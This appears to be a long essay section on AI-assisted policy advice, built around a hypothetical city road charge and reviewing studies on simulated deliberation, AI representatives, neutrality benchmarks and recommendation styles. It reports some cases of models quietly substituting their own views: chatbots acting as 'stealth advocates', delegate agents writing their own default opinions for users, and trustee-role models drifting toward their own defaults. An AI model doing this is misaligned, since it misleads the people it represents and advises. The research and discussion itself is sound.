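Jang and colleagues compared simulated discussions with a real one about a policy choice much more like the road charge. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who took a side, 57 percent favored resuming at first, 59.3 percent after studying the issue, and 59.2 percent after a three-day session. The team created 498 agents from the records of real survey respondents, including their age, sex, province, occupation and party. Depending on the model, between 29 and 89 percent of the agents initially favored resuming.

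After discussion, a majority of agents opposed it in all six models. A government that relied on any of these simulations would have received the opposite of the real panel's recommendation. Yet the models reported the real outcome correctly when the team asked them directly.

The transcripts showed little sign of this. In the team's earlier discussions of the survey questions, the agents were respectful, gave reasons and increasingly answered each other's points. But agents that never saw one another's messages usually reached nearly the same views. The reactor simulation was much simpler than the real event, which had expert presentations and moderators, so a more detailed simulation might do better. Until someone shows that it does, an advisor shouldn't report a simulated change of mind as a forecast.

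### Simulated objections

A simulation needs much less accuracy to suggest an objection than to predict a vote. Federal agencies in the United States invite public comments on proposed rules, and these comments provide a good test. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) asked language models to comment on 558 sets of proposed rules and compared the models' points with those in real comments.

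Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched one that a person had made. GPT-5 covered 38 percent of the human points when it wrote without personas and 60 percent when it wrote as seven kinds of stakeholder, such as a company or a labor union. Coverage rose mainly because the personas produced far more text. An official using them would also get many points that nobody raised. The output is still useful as a first list, since officials can discard weak objections, but it misses 40 percent of the public's points.

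The missing points followed a pattern. When a model and a real commenter addressed the same issue, most of the models agreed less often with labor unions than with any other group. About three-quarters of the unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models' points. GPT-5-mini seldom argued from personal experience. About 5 percent of the models' points opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 percent of the public's. Asking models to write as union members did not remove the skew. Newer models may do better than those tested, but a city that used personas like these to prepare for a hearing should expect more anger than the personas showed.

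Simulated stakeholders can also invent facts. When Le and colleagues simulated a federal AI research program, the agents playing Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership with each other, although the real companies had made separate commitments to the program.

*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that organizes such simulations for policymakers. A language model reads the policy question and lists stakeholders, each with a demographic profile and a set of values, or the user supplies the list. The agents then debate in a fixed format. Each proposal includes its supporting reasons, each objection must quote the argument it attacks, and an argument that nobody defends counts as lost. Finally, the system evaluates the proposals under several value systems, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

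When its agents fail to agree, KITA AI reports the disagreement as a result, along with the reasons behind each position. This avoids the pressure toward one shared text that critics saw in the Habermas Machine. For the road charge, the report could show that one agent rejects X because it takes money from poor households, while another supports it because it saves time. A councillor could learn from these arguments even if no real household had made them.

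The list of stakeholders matters most because, as Mayoral-Macau and colleagues write, "a missing voice cannot be recovered downstream". If the list has a commuter, a shopkeeper and a bus passenger but no night-shift driver, more rounds of debate won't supply the driver's view. Officials should compare the list with one from another source, such as a travel survey or a local charity. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues also warn that the output isn't a consultation with the population and that experts need to interpret it. They describe the system but give no results comparing its agents with real stakeholders, so disagreement among those agents is no better evidence of what the public thinks than agreement produced by another system.

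Simulations can be useful without being realistic. *AGORA* (2026), a simulation of deliberation about public transport, is meant only to show how changing one part of a process changes the result. A city could likewise add a night-shift driver to a simulated panel and see whether new objections appear.

If the new agent objects that the charge would start at 5 a.m., before the first bus, an official can check the bus timetable, then ask real night-shift drivers whether the gap affects them and what they would do. If they confirm the problem, the advisor can cite the timetable and the drivers, and doesn't need to cite the simulation. The advisor shouldn't say that "night-shift drivers oppose the charge" just because an agent playing one did.

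Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that governments shouldn't simulate a population without its participation. The people concerned should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and should be able to contest the results. They also want a named person to be responsible for each important choice, and someone other than the sponsor to validate the model. The researchers worry that a rough simulation becomes the baseline for later work once it enters the official record.

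These conditions would remove much of the speed that makes simulation attractive. They seem excessive for an official brainstorming objections to check with residents, but reasonable if the council wants to use simulated reactions as evidence for a decision. Luo and colleagues also raise the problem of misuse, which better accuracy would make worse. A council that could predict A's reactions well might use the predictions to find the wording least likely to provoke a complaint, without reducing the $200 loss.

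### Sending an AI representative

Delegation differs from simulation because a real person chooses the representative and can correct it. *Habermolt* reports on a public website of the same name where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It can then join discussions by itself, write an opinion, propose a group statement and rank the statements proposed by other agents. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement from these rankings. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them one of its recent actions.

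At the time of the report, the site's 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Through an agent, a night-shift worker could have a say in many decisions without attending any meetings.

The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike, though. On a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. The comparison included only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and similar texts can come from people who do agree. Even so, the pattern suggests that the model was filling gaps in its notes with its own usual answer. Similarly, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*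 (Gupta, 2026) describes a study in which digital twins, which are AI models of particular people, failed to reproduce those people's views.

Users are supposed to catch such errors, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have checked. Correcting the agent's notes affects its future opinions but not those it has already submitted in similar discussions.

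The ranking system also fills in missing views. When someone proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent next reviews it. Suppose an agent proposes exempting night-shift drivers from the road charge. A would rank that first, but the system puts it in the middle of A's ranking until A's agent returns.

*Habermolt* also tested ten ways of turning the same opinions into one group statement. The site's own method represented the agents best, but its statements were usually too general to act on. A single request for a specific statement produced the most practical text. Language models judged the statements, and their verdicts differed sharply on whether the specific ones represented the agents. One judge chose them over a standard AI-written statement in 87 percent of the clear verdicts, and the other in only 26 percent. Users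 didn't judge any of the statements, so the test can't show which ones they would have accepted.

If a city accepts opinions from AI representatives, it should at least keep a separate count of those that residents have read and approved. If 1,000 agents support a proposal but only 40 of their users have seen what the agents wrote, the council has heard from 40 people. Before an agent submits an opinion on a decision that could cost someone $200 a year, it should also interview its user about that decision.

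### Raising dissent in a meeting

The people in the room may also keep quiet. A junior official who knows that X would hurt night-shift drivers might not want to contradict three senior colleagues. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI help for someone in that position.

The team put 96 Korean participants into 24 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions steered them toward a safe option and the junior's toward a bolder one. The team told juniors that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Every group made one decision without AI and one with an AI system, which posted its own counterarguments at regular intervals. In half the groups, the junior could also send the AI system private messages, which it reworded and posted as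 its own. The seniors didn't know about this channel.

The table shows the juniors' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' rating | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and reworded messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Feeling safe to speak | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |

The counterarguments made juniors feel more satisfied and less marginalized, but not safer. One junior said that the AI system's disagreement made them feel less alone in the group. The private channel, which the team had designed to protect juniors, made them feel less safe. Interviews suggest this was because seniors found the AI system's messages easy to dismiss, so a junior who had sent one watched the group ignore their own view. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Lee and Lee (2026),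 in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, conclude that hiding who is speaking can also take away the speaker's sense of being heard.

Neither kind of help gave juniors much power. The final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. Only 12 juniors tried each kind, all of them played a role among strangers, and the system used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. A model that writes better might have been harder to ignore. But the experiment is a reason not to judge such tools by satisfaction alone, since juniors can enjoy a discussion more and still not get the decision they wanted.

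AI help can improve decisions when people hold different facts. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had information the others lacked, so a group could identify the best candidate only by sharing it. In some groups, an AI system that didn't know who the best candidate was summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement came too quickly. All three members chose correctly in 56.5 percent of the groups with this help and 32.6 percent of those without it. Because the system combined all three kinds of help, the experiment can't show how much arguing for an alternative contributed.

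A council discussing the road charge may have the same problem at first. One councillor knows the bus timetable, another knows how many people in her ward work nights, and neither realizes that the two facts are related. An AI system could bring out both facts by asking, "Who would lose most under X, and how do we know?" A junior official could then answer in her own name without having to start the argument.

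Once everyone has the facts, though, the choice between X and Y has no correct answer. The groups with AI help in Córdova and colleagues' experiment also voted unanimously more often, which was an advantage in a task with one best candidate. In a vote on the road charge, the same push toward agreement could lead a councillor to go along with the others while still objecting to A's loss. An AI system that helps run the meeting should therefore stop encouraging agreement when the dispute turns from facts to values, and ask whether anyone wants the minutes to record an objection.

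## Writing the advice so that tradeoffs and losers are visible

Councillors often read only a page or two before they vote, so the advisor has to fit what matters most onto those pages. Otherwise, the council can miss the advisor's findings about who loses, how the ranking depends on the weights, and what the night-shift drivers said.

Advice on a choice like the road charge should contain:

1. The options, including the status quo and anything that might leave nobody worse off.
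2. Who gains and who loses under each option, by how much, and compared with what.
3. The factual disagreements, with the state of the evidence and what would settle them.
4. The value disagreements, with the best case for each side, in terms its supporters would accept.
5. The judgment on which the choice turns.

The last item is easy to leave out. An advisor could list a dozen arguments for and against X and Y without telling councillors that the choice depends mostly on whether a dollar for A is worth more than about $3.35 for E. The two designs tie at that ratio (η = 0.6). The next section covers whether the advisor should also name the option it prefers.

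### Brokers and mapmakers

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles for experts who advise governments. He illustrated them with a visitor who asks where to eat. A "pure scientist" provides research on nutrition. A "science arbiter" answers factual questions, such as which restaurants are nearby. An "issue advocate" recommends one restaurant, and an "honest broker" gives the visitor a guide to all the restaurants in town.

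Pielke thought advocacy was legitimate if it was open. He was more worried about "stealth issue advocates", who promote one option while claiming only to report the science. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) point out in *Cartography of pathways* that researchers can do this without meaning to if they don't make their value assumptions clear. Some policymakers want such reports, because scientific authority helps them win support for a policy. A chatbot that responds to a request for "the evidence on road charges" by arguing for one option is also a stealth advocate, whatever its developers intended.

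But even a guide to every restaurant reflects someone's choices about what to include and whether to sort by price or distance. If the city's list included only X, Z and the option of no charge, the advisor would have ruled out Y without arguing against it.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch, who work on climate policy, also reject a common division of labor in which politicians choose the goals and experts find the means. They object that the means have side effects, which can give people reasons to change the goals. In their example, a government wants to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost, using carbon taxes and subsidies for renewable energy. The plan leads to large-scale farming of energy crops. This raises food prices, and clearing land for the crops releases more greenhouse gases. The government then has to add food security to its goals and might reconsider the 2°C limit.

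They want experts to work with the people affected to map several "pathways", each with its goals, means and consequences. In slides published by the Potsdam Institute (2014), Edenhofer described experts as "cartographers" of the alternatives.

Suppose the council asks for the design that creates the largest total gain. An advisor that takes this goal as fixed will name X without mentioning that it takes $200 a year from the poorest household. If councillors knew this, some might realize that they wanted the largest gain that doesn't make poor households worse off, which X can't provide. The advice should therefore state the goal the council gave and point out any side effect that might make the council reconsider it.

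Edenhofer and Kowarsch also argue that facts and values are always entangled, partly because words such as "efficiency" and "risk" both describe and evaluate. But they accept that people can still distinguish the purposes of statements, which is enough for a memo to list factual and value disagreements separately. For example, "X would cost A $200" and "that is too much to ask of A" call for different kinds of reply. When a word like "efficient" both describes and evaluates, the advisor can replace it with the figures.

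They admit that this kind of mapping is arduous. AI systems make the map much easier to produce, but the council would still have to read it. With 12 options and 20 groups of residents, there would be 240 effects to consider, so somebody has to shorten the map, and they may leave out the groups that lose.

### What governments cut in 2014

Edenhofer saw this happen as one of three co-chairs of the working group on reducing emissions at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. In April 2014, the group finished a report of more than 2,000 pages. Government delegations then met in Berlin to approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Representatives from 107 countries took part, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014).

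The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, published *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014) days after the meeting. He later told a reporter that governments had removed about 75 percent of his section's original text, according to an article from the Rainforest Journalism Fund. In a follow-up post, *Understanding the IPCC*, he explained that the governments objected to passages that conflicted with their positions in the climate negotiations and didn't dispute the science.

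One of the most conspicuous cuts concerned who was responsible for emissions. The Center for American Progress compared the summary with a leaked draft and found that governments had removed figures and text that sorted countries into four income groups. According to newspaper accounts cited in The Third Pole's *IPCC author slams report especially summary*, developing countries had objected to graphs of emission trends because they feared rich countries would use them to reopen the question of who should bear the burden.

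Two other scientists, Katharine Mach and Chris Field, defended the process. Field called the summary "one-hundred percent consistent with the science", but said some statements had ended up "like Christmas trees with 57 different qualifying statements". Mach et al. (2016) found that government review and approval had lengthened all eight of the panel's summaries from two rounds of reports. In the earlier round, the average length rose from 5,572 words to 7,270.

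Stavins and Field could both be right, because a summary can be accurate in every sentence and longer than its draft, yet still lack the breakdown that shows who would have to pay. The graphs and groupings deleted from the summary remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

Line-by-line approval is useful because a government can't easily disown a text it has approved. Department heads and party leaders often edit city memos in a similar way. To keep the losers from being edited out, the advisor can put the gains and losses on the first page and keep a public record of what each editor removed. An AI system can also compare the final memo with the full analysis and flag any group whose loss appears only in the analysis.

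### Answers that both sides approve of

Another way to judge advice is to ask people who disagree about an issue whether they approve of the advice. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes this as a test of neutrality. Stray borrowed the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors try to describe a dispute so that all the major participants accept the account of their own views.

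In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) based a large study on the proposal and released the data as PARETO. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be an answer's approval scores from the two sides of an issue. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer raises one score without lowering the other. The answer with maximum equal approval is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|.

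The team chose 20 American issues that depend heavily on values, such as abortion, gun control and a carbon tax. They adapted ten questions about each issue from Reddit posts and collected eight answers to every question. Five were ordinary answers, one from each of five models. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three. Two of these each argued for one side, and the third, "balanced" answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about tradeoffs. The 7,434 participants each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it.

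| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude's ordinary answer | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The team converted a five-point scale into numbers, with 0.5 for the middle and 0.75 for "agree", so the balanced answers' score of 0.68 means mild approval from both sides, not that 68 percent approved. These answers were on the frontier for 85 percent of the issues and had maximum equal approval on 60 percent. Grok's answers divided approval just as evenly between the two sides but were on the frontier for only 5 percent of the issues, because other answers usually pleased one side more without displeasing the other. The results are encouraging for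 anyone who writes advice, because a simple format did better than the models' usual answers.

Each side's approval was generally less than 10 percent lower for a balanced answer than for one written for that side. But it was 26 percent lower among conservatives on abortion, and 14 percent lower among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

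People can approve of the same answer and still disagree about policy, as when two people like the same account of the abortion debate but want opposite laws. If an advisor told the council that its memo on X had scored 0.68 with supporters and 0.69 with opponents, a councillor might infer that residents were close to a deal, which would be another false consensus.

The study also didn't test whether the answers named the people who would lose. Participants rated how much they approved of an answer, how biased and fair it was, how well it summarized the issue, and whether it included their own view. They may not be good at noticing when an answer leaves out what matters to other people. On average, their fairness ratings for a balanced answer and for one that argued only for their own side differed by 2 percent or less. A supporter of X might therefore see nothing unfair in a memo that leaves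 out A's $200 loss.

Averages can hide small groups of losers here too. Suppose 400 people oppose X, and 30 of them are night-shift drivers. If the drivers strongly disapproved of a memo that ignored them, and the other 370 opponents chose "agree", the average would still be 0.69.

### Counting the views in an answer

A different measure asks how many of the public's views an answer includes. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, call theirs the OvertonScore, after the Overton window, the range of views that count as reasonable in public debate. For each question,

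coverage = number of distinct views the answer represents / number of distinct views in the window.

The OvertonScore is the average coverage across all the questions.

To find the views, the team recruited 1,208 Americans. Each answered three of 60 questions in their own words, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well eight models' answers represented their perspective. Software grouped people who voted alike, and an answer counted as covering a group's view if the group's average rating was at least 4 out of 5.

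A question about gun control produced six views. An answer that included only stricter laws, which about 61 percent favored, and a mixed position held by about 5 percent would score 2/6, or 0.33. The team also calculated a score that weights each view by the number of people who hold it, which would give the same answer about 0.66. The weighted score is better for checking whether most readers will find their opinion in a memo, but the unweighted score shows more clearly that four views are missing.

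The models' average scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. The models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer ones may do better. In a 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 is substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions.

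An advisor could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity, the share of the views in an answer that people actually hold. If residents hold four views on the road charge and a memo lists ten, including all four, its coverage is 100 percent but its validity is 40 percent. A councillor would have to separate the four real views from the six that no resident holds.

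*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer views once the user's own belief is known. A councillor who asks "I support X, but what do others think?" may therefore get a narrower answer than one who just asks what people think.

### The companies' own tests

AI companies measure something closer to equal treatment. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. A model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than another, and refusing to answer without a good reason. OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier ones. It estimated that fewer than one in 10,000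 ChatGPT responses showed any sign of political bias, partly because few people ask politically slanted questions.

Anthropic's test uses pairs of prompts that approach the same topic from opposite political sides. It measures how well a model engages with opposing perspectives and how often it refuses to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66, according to Fortune (2025). Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged nobody agrees on how to define or measure political bias.

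Stray and colleagues object that the companies' tests cover only the divide between American liberals and conservatives and don't use human raters. A bigger problem for a city is that an even-handed model can still leave out who loses. If officials ask for the case for X and then the case for Y, a model that omits A's loss from the first and C's loss from the second has treated the two designs equally.

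| Measure | A high score means | How a memo could score well and still hide A's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum equal approval | Both sides approve about equally, and no other answer would please one side more at no cost to the other | People like A are a small part of their side |
| OvertonScore | Most groups find their view in the answer | The memo gives A's opinion but not the $200 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests | The model treats opposing political views alike | The memo omits the losers under every design |

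These measures are still worth using, because a memo won't help the council decide if half its members distrust it. But they can't replace checking the memo against the table of effects.

### How close to neutral an advisor can get

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no AI system can be fully neutral, because a moderate position is still a position and saying nothing favors whichever side is already stronger. Models also learn from data that people have selected, and a model that was neutral on average could still give a biased answer to a particular question.

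Part of this argument depends on a very strict standard of neutrality. If moderation and silence both count as taking sides, no human official has ever been neutral either. But Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways for developers to approximate neutrality rather than give up on it, and they quote the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

An AI system can handle a single question in four ways. It can refuse to answer, offer related information instead of a direct answer, present all the reasonable views, or give a biased answer and label it as biased. Refusing is a poor choice for a policy advisor, because the council may keep the status quo by default. Related information can also mislead. In the paper's example, someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and a system that replies with the current share may seem to endorse it.

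Presenting all the reasonable views suits disputes about values, but it can lead to long answers and make weak claims look as credible as strong ones. The advisor can be partly as open as it would be in a labeled answer if it states the choices it had to make. For the road charge, these include the baseline, the options it left out and how it grouped households.

The other four techniques apply to whole systems or to all the systems people use. One is to give everyone roughly the same answer, whatever information the system has about them. A council could test this by having members of different parties ask the same question from their own accounts. Fisher and colleagues also consider giving each user a system with leanings like their own, which would be a bad idea for a council because supporters of X and supporters of Y would arrive at the meeting with different memos. The remaining techniques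 are to publish a system's leanings and to keep many different systems in use.

### Facts that don't have two sides

An advisor that tries hard to be balanced can make a settled fact look disputed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a passage quoted by Schubert, wrote that arguments about simple facts should turn out one-sided, because strong evidence is seldom found on both sides. But an action with many consequences will usually have some good ones and some bad ones. The advisor should therefore expect good arguments for and against adopting X, but not for and against the claim that X charges drivers at rush hour.

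*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) warns that a system that tries to give all the reasonable answers will create false balance if its developers define "reasonable" badly. The paper counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The second condition works for values, but it also counts popular factual mistakes as reasonable.

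Suppose 40 percent of residents believe Y would take money from poor households, because road charges often do. A memo that presented this belief as one side of a debate would mislead the council. The advisor could instead write, "Y would leave household A $200 a year better off. Forty percent of residents believe it would cost poor households money." The council needs both facts, since it may have to correct this mistaken belief before residents will accept Y.

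The advisor can also make the opposite error and present an uncertain estimate, such as D's $20 loss under Y, as settled. Whether a question is settled depends on the evidence, and the number of people who disagree is a poor guide to that. If a drivers' club rejects the traffic forecast but offers no data, the memo can report the objection without widening the range of the estimate. If the club has its own traffic counts, the advisor should check them and may need to change the estimate.

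Stray and colleagues hope that measuring approval will push models toward accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. They haven't tested this, and measuring approval wouldn't reveal a mistake that both sides share.

Some views on values are also too marginal for a short memo. Stray and colleagues suggest a proportional cutoff, much like the one for sets of group statements. If the memo had room for four positions, a group with similar views would be guaranteed a place if it made up at least a quarter of the residents. In an earlier essay, Stray argues that the cutoff should also depend on context. He thinks an AI system usually needn't argue that the earth is flat, but should include the best arguments for it if the user believes it or if an important policy depends on the question. A councillor who holds an unusual view of road charges should likewise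 get a serious answer to it, even if the memo for the whole council leaves that view out.

An advisor can choose which arguments to include by how many people hold them, but it should choose which losses to include by how large they are and who bears them. Night-shift drivers who make up 3 percent of a city would be too few for their view to be one of the four positions the advisor presents, but what they would lose under a policy is still one of its effects.

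### Two memos on the road charge

Here is a memo that a hurried official, or a chatbot asked for a positive summary, might write:

> All three designs would reduce traffic. Design X offers balanced benefits. It would leave households $190 a year better off on average, and three in five would gain. Y and Z also have advantages, but their average gains are much smaller. Some households may need to adjust to a new charge. Views on fairness differ, and the council may wish to consider support for those affected.

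The second memo uses the same analysis:

> The council can adopt X, Y or Z, or have no charge, and each design leaves some households worse off than no charge would. Under X, E gains $900 a year, D $300 and C $50, while A loses $200 and B $100, and A and B have the lowest incomes. Under Y, A gains $200 a year and B $150, while C loses $150, E $100 and D about $20. The estimate for D could be off by $30 either way, and new traffic counts would narrow the range. Under Z, C gains $80 a year, A $50 and B $40, while E loses $110 and D $40. With no charge, nobody's position changes, but A goes without the $200 it would gain from Y, and E without the $900 it would gain from X. Using each design for part of the year might leave all five households $28 to $94 better off, but nobody has tested this, and the figures leave out the cost of switching. People who accept these figures can still disagree.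 Supporters of X can argue that it creates by far the largest total gain, $950, and that the council could help A and B in other ways. Supporters of Y can reply that A and B need the money most and that promised help may never arrive. Supporters of Z can point out that it helps the three poorest households and costs nobody more than $110. Opponents of any charge can argue that the council shouldn't make a household worse off without its consent. The choice between X and Y depends mainly on whether a dollar for A is worth more than about $3.35 for E. Councillors who most want to avoid large losses have a reason to prefer Z or no charge.

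| Wording in the first memo | What it hides | What the second memo says instead |
|---|---|---|
| "Balanced benefits" | E gets $900 of the $1,250 in gains | Each household's gain |
| "$190 a year better off on average" | The two poorest households lose | A loses $200 and B loses $100 |
| "Their average gains are much smaller" | A and B do best under Y | A gains $200 and B gains $150 under Y |
| "Some households may need to adjust" | Which households, how much they lose and that they lose it every year | The losers under each design |
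| "Views on fairness differ" | What the views are and which option each supports | The case for each option |
| "Support for those affected" | Nobody has agreed to pay for any | Promised help may never arrive |
| No mention of having no charge | The council can reject all three designs | No charge, listed as an option |

Every sentence in the first memo is true, so checking its facts wouldn't reveal the problem. Some officials would prefer it because it is much shorter and doesn't give opponents of X a figure to put on a leaflet. But the second memo still fits on about one page, and opponents would probably find the $200 loss anyway once A started paying.

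The advisor can test a draft by giving it to someone who hasn't seen the analysis and asking who loses most under each design. A reader of the second memo should be able to answer that A loses most under X, C under Y and E under Z, but a reader of the first would have to guess.

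## Deciding whether to recommend an option

The longer of the two memos gives a councillor the facts and the main arguments but no recommendation on which design to adopt. If she asks for one, the advisor can follow any of four policies.

| Policy | Answer to "Which design should the city adopt?" |
|---|---|
| List the options only | "Here are the four options and what each would do to each household." |
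| Recommend conditionally | "X if you think a dollar for A is worth less than about $3.35 for E, and Y if you think it is worth more." |
| Recommend by the client's stated values | "You said you most want to help the poorest households, so Y." |
| Recommend by its own judgment | "Y, because A and B need the money most." |

The last two answers both name Y, but if the councillor had said she wanted the largest total gain, the third would have changed to X and the fourth would still have been Y.

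### Listing the options

Voters can remove councillors but not an AI advisor, which is a good reason for the advisor to give a list without recommending an option. If option X costs A $200, A can vote against the councillors who adopted it. A list is also sensible when the advisor knows nothing about what the client values.

But a list may be little help to an official with ten other items on the agenda. Andrew Hall's *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor* (2026) describes asking GPT-5.4 how to vote in a US congressional election. The model declined to recommend anyone, explained what was on the ballot and offered to compare the parties' positions with his values. Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, thought this was better than what models did a year earlier. He complained, though, that the model repeated candidates' claims about themselves without checking their voting records, which left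 the voter to work out which claims were true.

Like the Pareto extension rule, a bare list gives the council no reason to choose one option over another. It also doesn't remove the advisor's influence. An official who is short of time may choose the first option listed, or the one her department already wanted.

### Attaching conditions

A conditional recommendation on the road charge could read:

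The choice between X and Y depends on how much more a dollar matters to household A, with an income of $20,000, than to household E, with an income of $150,000. X is better if you think a dollar for A matters less than about $2.85 for E, and Y is better if you think it matters more than about $3.35. In between, the choice depends on the traffic forecast, because X is better if E would gain $900 a year and Y is better if E would gain only $700. If you mainly want to avoid large losses, Z or no charge may be better than either.

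The advisor has done all the arithmetic and left only the value judgment to the council, so two councillors who disagree about that judgment can both use the same paragraph.

Many people don't know how many of E's dollars one of A's is worth to them, so the advisor may have to ask about specific schemes. If the councillor would support a scheme that cost E $400 and gave A $100, she values A's dollar at more than $4 of E's and should choose Y. If she would reject a scheme that cost E only $250 and gave A the same $100, she values A's dollar at less than $2.50 of E's and should choose X. If she would accept the second scheme but reject the first, she is close to the tie, and either design is defensible by her own standard.

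An official could also pick whichever condition justifies the design she already wanted. She is less likely to do this if she answers the questions before she learns which design each answer favors. The advisor should include only the conditions that would change the choice, because a condition for every theory of welfare would turn the paragraph into another long list.

### Following the client's values

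A client who has already said what she cares about may want a straight answer. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gives some evidence that a model can provide one. If the German voters studied had followed Gemini's advice, just over half would have voted for a party closer to their policy views than the one they chose, while just over 12 percent would have ended up with a worse match. Die Linke and BSW voters would have gained on average, but they also had the most to lose from following Gemini instead of the study's expert-based model.

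Andrew Hall thinks an advisor should accept the values people declare, without inferring other values from their background, but should check every claim about which option serves those values. If a councillor who wants to help poor households reads in a leaflet that X would do so, the advisor should tell her that X would cost A $200 a year.

Stated values are often too vague to settle a choice, though. "I want to help working families" could mean helping B, who gains most from Y, or D, who gains most from X. A more serious objection is that the client's values may leave out the people who lose. If E asks which design to support and says that saving time and money is all that matters, an advisor following those values would recommend X without considering A's loss.

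### Delegates and trustees

In 1774 the politician Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them his judgment and betrays them if he gives it up for their opinion. Political theorists call such a representative a trustee, and they call one who does what the voters want a delegate. The same case can be made for an AI advisor that uses its own judgment, because it may know more about road charges than anyone on the council and could notice that a popular belief about them is wrong.

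*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models vote as delegates and as trustees. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 invented American voters, and four models then voted on their behalf. Some of the policies were contested, such as a higher minimum wage. Others came from five topics on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and water fluoridation.

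As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored from 0 to 100 how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no" in each of six five-year periods. One version of the test combined the scores with the formula

*U*(α) = Σ α^t *u*ₜ, for *t* = 0 to 5,

where *u*ₜ is the score for period *t* and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much later periods count. The trustee voted for whichever answer had the higher total. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 70 in the other five, while "no" scores 55 throughout. If α is close to 0, only the first period matters and the trustee votes no. If α is 1, "yes" wins by 390 to 330. The vote changes at an α of about 0.51.

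The team also asked each model for its own opinion, with no voter in mind, and called this its default. The table shows how often votes on the contested policies matched the default.

| Votes on contested policies | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
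| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Voters earning under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Voters earning over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

The defaults on these policies leaned liberal. Where experts agreed, the trustee role mostly moved votes toward the experts' view. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. GPT-4o mini was an exception, partly because its answers on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

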